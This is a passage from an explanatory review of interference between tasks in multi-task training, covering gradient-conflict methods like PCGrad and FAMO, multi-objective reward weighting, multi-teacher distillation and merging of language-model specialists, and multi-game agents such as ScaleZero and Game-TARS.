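The projected gradients sum to (0.8, 1.4). A step of size η now lowers task 1's loss by 0.8η and task 2's by 1.0η, which looks better than the plain sum on both tasks.

Much of this improvement comes from taking a longer step, though. The plain sum has length 1.12 and the PCGrad sum has length 1.61. If we shrink the PCGrad step to the length of the plain one, task 1's loss falls by 0.55η and task 2's by 0.69η, which is slightly more than with the plain sum for task 1 and slightly less for task 2.

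Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved more generally that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks at each step. In the example, (0.8, 1.4) equals 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂, so the balance between the tasks moves only from 50:50 to about 52:48. With more than two tasks, PCGrad applies its projections in random order, which makes the weights partly random.

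They also found a case in which PCGrad stops too early. If two tasks have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 0), both projected gradients are zero, so training stops. The sum of the original gradients is (0.5, 0), and gradient descent using that sum would still lower the total loss.

### The dispute over plain sums

PCGrad is one of many methods that alter or reweight task gradients. The papers introducing these methods typically reported better results than training on the plain sum of losses. In 2022, two groups argued that these comparisons were unfair to the plain sum.

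Kurin and colleagues compared training on the plain sum of the task losses with PCGrad and several other methods on four benchmarks. These covered two digits in one image, 40 facial attributes, street scenes, and robot control with 10 or 50 tasks. With the plain sum, they used the regularisation and stabilisation techniques that people routinely use for single tasks, such as weight penalties and early stopping. None of the other methods consistently beat the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other methods took more than a week.

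Kurin and colleagues argue that the special methods mostly reduce overfitting. Without regularisation, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly drove the training loss on every facial attribute towards its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from fitting all 40 at once. A control experiment also supports their explanation. A method called GradDrop randomly discards gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. Kurin and colleagues discarded entries regardless of sign, and this worked about as well on the facial attributes.

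Xin and colleagues instead varied the weights in the sum. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese and changed the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve, where one language improved only if the other got worse. Every special method they tried landed on this curve, not beyond it. In most runs, the weights these methods chose hardly changed during training.

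Larger models, in contrast, improved the whole curve. A model with four times as many layers, trained on an ordinary weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second, while the original small model ran at 4.8 with a method that needed separate gradients for each task. For about the same computing time, enlarging the network worked better than processing its gradients. This suggests that the two languages were competing for capacity, as in the digit experiment.

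In their 2022 papers, Kurin and colleagues defend equal weights with good regularisation, while Xin and colleagues defend tuned weights. Equal weights did not always work well in Xin and colleagues' experiments. When they paired French (41 million examples) with Romanian (0.6 million), a split near 30:70 gave the best test results on both languages. The special methods settled near equal weights and generalised significantly worse. The two languages still traded off against each other in training loss, but not in performance on new text.

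*FAMO* (2023), a later alternative, adjusts task weights during training according to how fast each task is improving, and avoids most of the extra computation. In Minot and Schneider's tests with 100,000 small molecules, it had the lowest average error, 101% above their single-task baseline, compared with 133% for PCGrad and 164% for the plain sum. On a second dataset, about how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs, PCGrad did worse than the plain sum at every data size (66% against 35% with 100,000 compounds).

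These results show that other methods can clearly outperform an untuned plain sum. They are weaker evidence against Xin and colleagues, because the plain sum was tested at only one setting and not across a range of weights. FAMO only changes the weights, so a well-chosen fixed weighting might have done as well.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, also blame the weighted sum. They trained models to write reports on chest X-rays and do related clinical tasks, such as classifying diseases. Their method adjusts the direction of the joint gradient and then increases its length. Across eight existing systems, it improved the average clinical accuracy of the reports by 2.3% on one dataset and 1.9% on another. Because the method lengthens the step, the obvious control is a weighted sum with a retuned learning rate.

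As of 2026, I think the 2022 papers have the stronger general argument. Special methods sometimes help, particularly when data are scarce or nobody has tuned the weights, but which method helps varies by dataset. Kurin and colleagues acknowledged that the plain sum may do badly in some settings. One such setting may be training language models to satisfy several objectives at once.

### Interference between objectives in alignment training

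Developers want a language model's answers to be correct, concise, clear and safe. They often combine a reward for each objective into one score and use reinforcement learning to raise it. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of combining rewards or gradients, including a simple weighted sum and FAMO. They used mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

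With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth failed to learn. With the similar-sized Qwen3-1.7B and the same training procedure, only the weighted sum had this loss of accuracy, and seven methods improved all three objectives. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, accuracy again fell on every one except Qwen3-8B. The interference also appeared when the objectives' gradients did not strongly conflict, so a conflict rate would not have reliably predicted it.

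Lu and Jiang explain this with a covariance law. Let rₘ be the reward for objective m, and s the combined score. After a small training step of size η,

change in average rₘ ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s)

The covariance is computed over the model's current answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective.

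As an invented example, suppose a model gives a long correct answer half the time and a short wrong answer the other half. An answer scores 0.4 for being correct plus 0.6 for being short, so the long correct answer gets 0.4 and the short wrong one gets 0.6. The covariance between correctness and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05. With η = 1, one step lowers accuracy from 50% to 45%, and ten steps lower it to 12%.

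A short correct answer would score 1.0 and satisfy both objectives, but this model never gives one. If more than a fifth of its answers were short and correct, and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, the covariance would be positive and the same weights would raise accuracy. Whether the objectives interfere therefore depends on what the model can already do, which may partly explain why two models of similar size behaved so differently.

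The law also suggests giving an objective more weight when its covariance falls too low. In Lu and Jiang's tests on mathematics problems, this remedy gave a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum. Accuracy still dropped from its peak, but by 0.101 instead of 0.149.

This kind of interference is weak evidence about a network's internal organisation. The example depends only on the probabilities of different answers, not on neurons or weights, so two objectives can interfere even in a network with unlimited capacity, however its computation is organised.

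### Why a cosine near zero says little

Measured conflict ranges from severe to barely detectable. In the tiny networks that Wu and colleagues trained to copy and compare bits, the average cosine was −0.81 with three hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues report a negative ratio of 53.8% between writing reports and the clinical tasks, which they call a substantial conflict. But unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product about 50% of the time. With 100 independent batches, chance alone would often produce a figure that far from 50%. With 10,000 batches, it almost never would, but the conflict could still be very slight.

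In Chen and colleagues' video network, the cosines between the three tasks were negative early in training and then settled near zero. A method designed to remove conflict did not change where they settled. Chen and colleagues conclude that their tasks hardly interfere. The cosines alone are not good evidence for this, but it may well be true, since adding the other two tasks changed the score on events by less than a point.

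Two random directions in a space of D dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√D, which is 0.0001 for a network with 100 million weights. Unrelated gradients in a large network are therefore almost perpendicular, and even a cosine of −0.01 could be far beyond what chance would produce. The formula gives only a rough idea of the chance level, because the gradients of real networks tend to concentrate in fewer directions than there are weights.

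Noise can make a severe conflict between tasks look like almost none. Each measured gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so it contains a random part. Suppose two tasks have true gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.8, and each batch adds independent noise of length 5. On average, the noise does not change the dot product, but it increases each gradient's length to √26. The measured cosine is then about −0.8/26, or −0.03.

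A simple check is to compare the gradients from two batches of the same task. In this example their cosine would be about 1/26, or 0.04, even though the true gradients are identical. Dividing the measured cosine between tasks by this value recovers −0.8. Averaging also helps, and Patapati and Noronha measure conflict using a running average of each task's recent gradients. If the weights barely move over 25 steps, averaging the gradients from those steps cuts the noise to length 1, and the measured cosine becomes −0.4.

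A single cosine for the whole network can also hide differences between layers. If the dot product is +0.5 in the early layers and −0.5 in the later ones, the total is zero. The total would also be zero if the tasks used entirely separate weights, or if the network had finished learning and only noise remained.

Conflict rates have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how strong each conflict is. Wu and colleagues trained adapters on BERT for a common-sense task and a mathematics task. As they increased the adapters' capacity, the conflict rate tended to rise while the cosines shrank towards zero. Conflict became more frequent but weaker, because cosines clustered around zero are often slightly negative.

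### Conflict on the way to a shared solution

Two tasks' gradients can conflict only on weights that affect both tasks. If the tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the dot product of their gradients is exactly zero. A clearly negative cosine is therefore evidence that the tasks still share weights at that point in training, and it does not mean that they must end up with separate machinery.

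Conflict between tasks also depends on the current values of the weights. For example, a network with two weights, x and y, might output x for task 1, where the target is 3, and x + y for task 2, where the target is 5. The loss for each task is half the squared error. At x = 4 and y = 0, the output is one too high for task 1 and one too low for task 2. The gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, −1), with a cosine of −0.71.

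Training on the plain sum still ends at x = 3 and y = 2, where both outputs are correct and both tasks use x. If training starts from x = 0 and y = 0, the gradients are (−3, 0) and (−5, −5), which agree, and the final weights are the same. The amount of conflict during training therefore doesn't measure how much the tasks share in the final network.

Larger networks can also learn tasks that conflict during training. In Wu and colleagues' bit experiment, the average cosine was still negative at widths where the network solved every task. That average covers all of training, so some of the conflict may have come from early on. Training might resolve a conflict between two tasks by moving them onto separate weights or by finding a solution that works for both, as in the two-weight example. The cosine can end up near zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the trained network.

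## Comparing one language model with merged specialists

After general pretraining, many developers of large language models now train a separate copy of the model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then train a single student to imitate all the copies. They do this instead of training one model on all the domains together. Comparing the two methods is something like running a transfer test on a huge scale. If the student beats a jointly trained model, the domains probably interfere with each other when a network learns them together.

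### How DeepSeek-V4 combines its specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, describes the procedure. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, DeepSeek trains a separate copy of the pretrained model in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the copy learns to reproduce good example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each specialist is a complete model, unlike the expert layers inside it.

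DeepSeek then uses multi-teacher on-policy distillation to train one student model, with more than ten of these specialists as teachers. The student generates its own answer to a prompt. The specialist for the prompt's domain computes its next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Because the student generated the text, training corrects it in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which may never occur in a specialist's answers.

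The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each specialist:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, πᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist. At one position in the text, with v running over all possible next tokens,

KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ) = Σᵥ π_θ(v) · log(π_θ(v) / πᵢ(v))

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the next token must be "plus" or "minus". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the log ratios, so the loss is large when the student gives high probability to tokens to which the specialist gives low probability.

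This distillation replaces a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed domains that DeepSeek used in its previous model. DeepSeek says it made the change because mixed reinforcement learning and direct merging of weights often degrade performance.

### Why developers train separately

Kuaishou's video and language model uses thirteen teachers for skills that include safety, mathematics, reading text in images, counting and tool use. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), mixing the domains directly may cause interference. The model may give overly short answers after reinforcement learning on reasoning, or use too much tool-call formatting after training as an agent. Kuaishou also wants to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills.

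Other developers give similar reasons. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) mentions that updates compete in joint training, and that the result of training on one domain after another may depend on the order. Models of very different sizes use the practice, with four specialists for MNN-Pocket-0.3B and seven for *Motif 3* (2026). The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that good performance in several domains was hard to achieve with joint reinforcement learning. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a jointly trained model that was a strong generalist but fell short of the best achievable performance in some subdomains.

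Developers also have a reason to train specialists separately that is unrelated to interference. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, point out that each specialist can have its own training algorithm, rewards and infrastructure, so developers can improve many skills in parallel. This would be attractive even if joint training worked equally well, so the popularity of separate training is weak evidence of interference. A direct comparison of joint and separate training is much more informative.

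### Joint reinforcement learning as the control

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. All training runs started from the same fine-tuned model. Each of five specialists had 400 steps of reinforcement learning in its own domain, and a student then learned from all five by on-policy distillation. The joint model had 1,000 steps on a mixture of the five domains, an average of 200 per domain. The table gives one benchmark for each domain.

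| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Domain's own specialist | Joint training | Student of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

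Across the study's nine benchmarks, the jointly trained model averaged 61.2 and the distilled student 61.6. But the joint run took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the time needed for the five specialists and the distillation. When the specialists also had 200 steps each, joint training scored 4.15 points higher. The joint model was clearly worse than the specialist only in coding.

Reinforcement learning in one domain can substantially affect a specialist's performance in another. Training on mathematics raised the science score from 42.7 to 58.5, more than training on science did. Training on instructions raised the mathematics score from 56.0 to 67.8. Training in any one of the four other domains changed the tool-use score by at most 0.6 points, but the jointly trained model still scored higher on tool use than the tool-use specialist. Training in other domains apparently improved tool use only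 when the model also practised using tools.

Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B. They measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model a combined model recovered. A score of 100% means that the combined model matched the best specialist scores in total. Joint training recovered 102.3% for a combination of mathematics, instructions and agent tasks, and 100.3% for three kinds of agent task. Both results differ from 100% by less than the standard deviation between runs (5.2 and 1.2 points respectively), so joint training was about as good as the specialists.

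*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that joint training of a four-billion-weight model on four tasks outperformed the specialists, averaging 47.7 against their 44.7. Multi-teacher distillation quickly approached the specialists' average and then stopped improving. A new method, which uses the teachers to guide reinforcement learning instead of only imitating them, produced a single model of the same size that averaged 58.8 and beat each specialist on that specialist's task.

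These results contradict the idea that joint reinforcement learning is generally worse. They do not directly refute DeepSeek, whose models are hundreds of times larger and cover more domains. Adding two more domains might also create a conflict that did not exist among the five. Still, the burden is on those who claim that joint training fails to show a comparison with a well-tuned joint run.

### When one teacher's feedback dominates

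Distillation can also make skills interfere with each other. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, then compared students that learned from one specialist with students that learned from all three. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | 9 billion weights | 4 billion | 2 billion |
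|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Best student of a single specialist | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Student of all three | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Student of all three, feedback rescaled | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the specialists' recorded answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

Without rescaling, learning from all three specialists was no better than learning from the best one. The four-billion-weight student started with a score of 52.2 on mathematics. Its score rose to 53.9 when it learned only from the mathematics specialist but fell to 50.2 when it learned from all three, which looks like negative transfer.

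The cause was mostly the scale of the feedback. For each token the student writes, the feedback is log p(teacher) − log p(student). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the feedback is +0.7. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the feedback is −3.0. The instruction specialist's feedback varied far more than the mathematics specialist's, and it accounted for 94% of the four-billion-weight student's combined gradient at the start of training.

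Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore multiplied each domain's feedback by the overall standard deviation divided by the domain's own, keeping the multiplier between 0.25 and 4. For example, if the overall standard deviation is 1, mathematics with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 2, and instructions with a standard deviation of 4 gets 0.25. The student then scored 54.0 on mathematics, so the apparent negative transfer disappeared even though the network, prompts and teachers were the same.

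Turning down only the instruction feedback gave most of the improvement. In the two larger models, fixed weights worked about as well as adaptive ones, which resembles the earlier finding that a well-tuned weighted sum can match special methods. Even with rescaling, on-policy distillation scored lower than fine-tuning on recorded answers at every model size, although the amount of computation and the length of the training answers differed.

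Xie and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that fine-tuning on recorded answers was nearly as accurate as on-policy distillation, which used 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU hours. The learning rate alone could change the fine-tuned model's validation score by up to 11.3 points, so tuning matters here, as it did for the gradient methods.

### A teacher's influence outside its domain

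A specialist can affect what a student model learns outside the specialist's own domain, even when each prompt is assigned to the right specialist. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a student with 1.5 billion weights learned from two teachers. The one that was better at mathematics taught only on mathematics prompts, and the other, which was much better at science and following instructions, taught on prompts for those tasks.

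When the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts rose from one half to 25 out of 27, the student's scores in science, coding and instruction following fell towards that teacher's lower scores. Li, Kong and colleagues call this a seesaw, because giving one teacher more prompts pulls several of the student's abilities towards that teacher's level. They then swapped the teachers' domains and used a different student. Giving more mathematics prompts to the teacher that was good at science raised the scores in the same three areas, so the choice of teacher mattered a great deal, whichever domain it taught.

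In the most surprising case, increasing the share of mathematics prompts lowered the accuracy of a student with seven billion weights on four mathematics tests. The student's mathematics teacher came from a different base model. Its science and instruction teacher shared the student's base model and was also very good at mathematics. The student was learning much of its mathematics from this second teacher's feedback on science and instruction prompts.

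If the model were a strict library of specialists, training on mathematics prompts would not change the parts used for science. The seesaw is evidence that the domains share some weights that affect performance. Those weights might control something as general as how long to reason before answering, so the seesaw does not show that mathematics and science use the same method. The interference that Kuaishou describes, with short answers and unwanted tool calls, also seems to involve general behavior more than knowledge. The experiments used only two teachers at a time and mostly reasoning tasks, so the pattern could differ with thirteen teachers.

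Some combinations of domains interfere much less than others. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* that mathematics and coding generally kept or improved their single-domain performance when one student model learned both. Medicine did worse when paired with either, and gradients conflicted in a large proportion of layers. Checking each correction against the other domain's teacher raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points, which means the training procedure caused much of the harm.

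### Merging the weights directly

Specialists trained from the same starting model can also be combined by simple arithmetic. Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the starting model, 2.3 in the mathematics specialist and 1.9 in the coding specialist. The changes are +0.3 and −0.1. Adding both changes to the starting weight gives 2.2, while adding their average gives 2.1. Doing this for every weight produces a merged model without further training.

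In Xie and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the best merges recovered 98.9% and 99.0% of the specialists' gains. Merging worked less well in smaller models and when the specialists had overlapping abilities. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists by calculating, for each layer, the weights that best match the specialists' outputs on their own answers. The merged model was more accurate on average than any of the specialists.

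In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists in images and language. The equal-weight merge scored 67.6, compared with 58.1 for the starting model and 70.9 for the best specialist in each domain. Fifty distillation updates then raised the merged model's score to 69.8. A model fine-tuned on data from all the domains scored only 65.9, but this is not a fair test of joint training, because the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning and that model was not.

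Merging doesn't always avoid interference. *USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for making specialists easier to merge, reports that mathematics and coding helped each other but mathematics and science harmed each other, both when training on mixed data and when merging separately trained models. In *To Mix or To Merge*, by contrast, mathematics training greatly improved science. Zhong and colleagues trained tool-using agents by distillation, so whether two domains are compatible seems to depend on the training method and data as well as the subject matter.

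They also compared how much training on each domain changed each weight. If the two changes are a and b, their coupling is 2|ab| / (a² + b²), which is 1 for changes of equal size and about 0.2 if one is ten times the other. Mathematics and coding, which helped each other, mostly changed different weights, so most weights had a coupling near zero. For mathematics and science, many more weights changed by similar amounts.

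Overlap between weight changes is therefore a risky measure of shared computation. Mathematics and coding may both rely on computation learned in pretraining that neither specialist had to change. They could then share a great deal of computation and still have a coupling near zero.

### From one set of weights to its organisation

According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), multi-teacher distillation aims to produce a single model that is the same size as each specialist and keeps all of their abilities. Xie and colleagues' students came close. If a joint run on the same domains did worse, the cause would not be a lack of capacity, because weights that support all the skills exist in a network of that size, but that joint training had not reached them. Such a gap would be evidence that joint optimisation is hard, at least with the recipe used.

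The distillation loss compares only output probabilities, so it is the same whether the student produces those outputs with separate modules or shared machinery. Distilling specialists into one student is therefore not evidence that the student has separate modules. The specialists also share everything they learned in pretraining, so comparing them mainly tests what the later training added.

Even a procedure that keeps the domains apart throughout distillation leaves the question open. *Domain-Routed Delta Optimization for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) represents the weights of a three-billion-weight student as

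W = B + P₁ + P₂ + P₃

B is a fixed base model, and each of the other three components is trained on only one domain: mathematics, coding or instructions. The student uses the sum of all four for every prompt, so its performance on mathematics may depend on the coding component, P₂. One could test this by removing P₂ and measuring how much the mathematics score falls.

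## Comparing one agent with single-game specialists

Mathematics, coding and science overlap, so it is hard to tell what a language model trained on one of them has learned about the others. Video games are easier to separate because each has its own rules, controls and score. Researchers can train one agent, a system that chooses actions, on many games and compare it with specialists that each learned a single game.

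The agent has to play every game with the same weights. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes sharing weights from reusing a training method. DreamerV3, for example, uses one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but trains a separate specialist model for each.

### Putting scores on one scale

A score of 500 may be poor in one game and excellent in another, so researchers usually normalise scores against random play and a human player:

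normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the human scores 1. Suppose random play earns 10 points in game E and the human earns 30. A specialist with 90 points has a normalised score of 80/20 = 4, and a generalist with 190 points has 9. Both numbers are large mainly because the human did little better than chance. Here are invented normalised scores for five games:

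| Game | Specialists | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| E | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 1.52 | 2.38 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The generalist is worse at four of the five games, yet its mean is 57% higher because of game E. The median better represents the typical game here, but it hides failures. If the generalist scored zero on A and B, its median would still be 0.8. Comparing the two scores game by game is safest.

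As in other transfer tests, the generalist also needs as much experience of each game as that game's specialist had. If 26 specialists take 100,000 steps each, the generalist should take 2.6 million steps in total.

Even a fair tie on the training games doesn't show how the generalist is organised internally, since it may have stored 26 separate solutions. Testing it on games it never trained on is a separate way to check whether anything it learned is useful elsewhere. How new those games are matters a lot, because a new map usually keeps the rules and controls, while a new game may change both. According to Luo and colleagues, experiments with Atari games in 2018 showed that an agent can fail when only the game's mode changes.

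### Why some games crowd out others

Games with large rewards tend to produce large gradients, which can outweigh those from other games. Hessel and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* by rescaling each game's reward predictions. They added the method to IMPALA, a system that gathers experience on many machines in parallel.

Rescaling does not remove another problem, which Schaul and colleagues (2019) named "ray interference". A reinforcement-learning agent learns from its own attempts, so it gets little useful feedback in a game that it plays badly. Suppose it succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². This expression is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01, so p rises more than 600 times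 slower at the lower value. If the agent had correct actions to imitate, the rate would be proportional to p(1 − p)², and p would rise only about 13 times slower.

When an agent uses the same weights for two games and learning one interferes with learning the other, the game it is better at can dominate the updates and slow learning on the other. The agent then improves at one game at a time, with plateaus in between. A generalist that trails the specialists at one game may therefore need more training, and the games aren't necessarily incompatible.

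Agents that learn from recorded play avoid this dependence on their own success. Gato (2022) used one set of weights for Atari games, robotics and language. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) learned 41 Atari games from recorded play, and its developers then fine-tuned it on five held-out games. Fine-tuning tests whether the weights are a good starting point for learning a new game, not whether the agent can play it without further training.

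### ScaleZero against 26 specialists

In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called ScaleZero on 26 Atari games by reinforcement learning. They estimate that it needed roughly 0.2% of the experience that the PopArt agent needed. They compared ScaleZero with 26 copies of an earlier agent, UniZero, each trained on one game, and with a single UniZero trained on all 26.

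| Agent | Mean | Median | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one per game | 0.38 | 0.21 | 43.8 million each |
| UniZero, all games | 0.31 | 0.16 | 160.2 million |
| ScaleZero, all games | 0.39 | 0.16 | 366.4 million |

ScaleZero's mean score is 0.01 higher than the specialists', but its median is about a quarter lower. Pu and colleagues attribute the lower median to a few difficult games. However, a few very low scores would reduce the mean much more than the median, so the specialists probably also did better on games in the middle of the range.

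ScaleZero has about eight times as many weights as one specialist but a third as many as all 26 specialists together. By design, each game has its own output layers, and these hold more than a fifth of ScaleZero's weights.

On 18 simulated robot-control tasks, ScaleZero had a lower mean than the specialists (769.7 against 787.2) but a higher median (887.3 against 875.1), the reverse of the Atari result. Pu and colleagues emphasise the mean for Atari and the median for the robot tasks, in each case the figure more favourable to ScaleZero.

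ScaleZero scored worse than the specialists on 11 robot tasks, better on five and the same on two. Its median was higher only because different tasks fell in the middle of the two lists. One of ScaleZero's two middle scores was 908.7 on a walking task, where the specialist scored 954.6. Most of the difference between the means comes from one task, spinning an object with a finger, on which ScaleZero scored 574.2 and the specialist 810.7. With only two random seeds per task, some of the smaller differences may be noise. Overall, ScaleZero comes close to the specialists but is slightly worse on a typical robot task.

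### Training specialists first

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent on five professional programs without human demonstrations. One model proposed increasingly difficult tasks, and another judged which of the agent's actions had helped. The agent's success rate before this training was 11.3%.

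Training one generalist on all five programs raised the success rate to 30.6%, while five specialists averaged 32.2% on their own programs. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned a generalist on successful runs from the specialists and continued its reinforcement learning on all five programs. This generalist reached 34.5%.

As with the distilled language models, the direct generalist's lower score therefore suggests that joint training made learning harder, not that the network was too small. But the staged method also included the specialists' training and an extra round of fine-tuning, so some of its advantage may come from more training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, where each domain got the same number of steps under both methods, joint reinforcement learning did better than distilling specialists.

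### Adding data from other games

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that controls every game through the same keyboard and mouse actions. Its training data covered more than 500 games. A version trained without games other than Minecraft succeeded at 42% of Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised this to 65%, and adding image tasks and records of other computer work raised it to 72%.

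The amount of data grew along with its variety, so the apparent strong positive transfer may partly reflect the extra data. No model was trained on an equal amount of extra Minecraft data as a control. Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the radiology researchers, varied the amount and variety of data separately across 120 training configurations. As Luo and colleagues summarise the results, more data improved performance in the training worlds, while more variety improved transfer to related worlds and did little for distant ones. Skill with the controls came early and transferred widely, while later learning helped only in the training worlds and related ones.

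ByteDance also compared Game-TARS with agents built for Minecraft, including OpenHA, an earlier leader. The third row below shows a version that started from a public model with seven billion weights and trained only on games.

| Success rate in Minecraft (%) | Exploring and handling objects | Crafting menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHA | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| Game-TARS, main small version | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
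| Game-TARS, games only | 50.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 |

The main version did about twice as well as OpenHA, but the games-only version had less than half that advantage. Much of the lead therefore seems to depend on the starting model or on data from outside games, and the success rate alone does not measure how much the games help one another.

Game-TARS also played four browser games that were new to it. In two of them, its best result from at least five runs beat the best result from at least four human newcomers. The games paused while it chose an action, which can matter more than differences in training. On four benchmarks that Luo and colleagues report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 with pauses and 17.6 without them. Gamer, a much smaller model trained on gameplay, scored 33.9 and 29.5, so removing the pauses reversed their order.

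### Transfer to two unseen browser games

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization*, tested transfer to new games more directly. They used simple programs with access to each game's internal state to train a student model with four billion weights, which saw only screenshots and instructions. After training on Boxel Rebound and Stack, the student played GeoDash, which requires jumping over spikes. Another student, trained on Breakout, NS-Shaft and Cubefield, played Doodle Jump, which requires steering towards platforms.

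The entries below give the number of successes in 30 runs on the first task in the unseen game. Each specialist learned one of the source games, so no agent had trained on the unseen game.

| Player | GeoDash | Doodle Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0 | 3 |
| Best single-game specialist | 14 | 6 |
| Fixed rhythm of actions, no images | 16 | 0 |
| Student of all teachers, equal weights | 7 | 8 |
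| Student of all teachers, adjusted weights | 26 | 24 |
| The same student, shown only the first image | 1 | 0 |

On GeoDash, jumping blindly at a fixed rhythm worked better than the best specialist, so a success rate around 50% is not evidence of transfer. The student's 26 successes are stronger evidence, especially because it almost always failed when the image stopped updating.

Every method failed all 30 runs of the second task in each game. These failures are not evidence against transfer either, because reaching the first target takes 75 to 80 steps, the second target is at least twice as far, and a run ends after 100 steps.

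Learning from more games helped only when the teachers were compatible. A scene in Cubefield may look like one in NS-Shaft, but Cubefield's teacher steers away from blocks while NS-Shaft's steers towards platforms. Yi and colleagues trained a visual specialist on each source game, tested it on the others, and gave more weight to corrections from games whose specialists' moves there differed least from the correct ones. Corrections from NS-Shaft got a multiplier of 2.00 and those from Cubefield 0.26. PCGrad, which treats the teachers equally, never succeeded in either unseen game.

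In further tests on six unseen games, the gains were generally smaller on games less like the source games. For the student taught timing, progress rose by 19.8 points on the most similar game and 3.9 on the least similar. The transferred skills seem fairly specific, such as when to jump or which way to steer, since a general procedure for learning any game should have produced a more even benefit.

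### Inside a multi-game agent

ScaleZero uses one general procedure, supplied by its programmers, in every game. A conventional program runs a tree search of 50 simulations and uses the network's predictions to compare possible moves. The network could still make those predictions with parts specialized for particular games, parts reused across games, or one method common to all of them.

Pu and colleagues examined UniZero's internals because joint training had failed. When trained on eight games, it quickly mastered Pong, but its score on Seaquest rose and then collapsed while many of its neurons became nearly inactive. Giving the network the identity of the game barely helped. Rebalancing the gradients made each step about 40% slower and worked only for some games.

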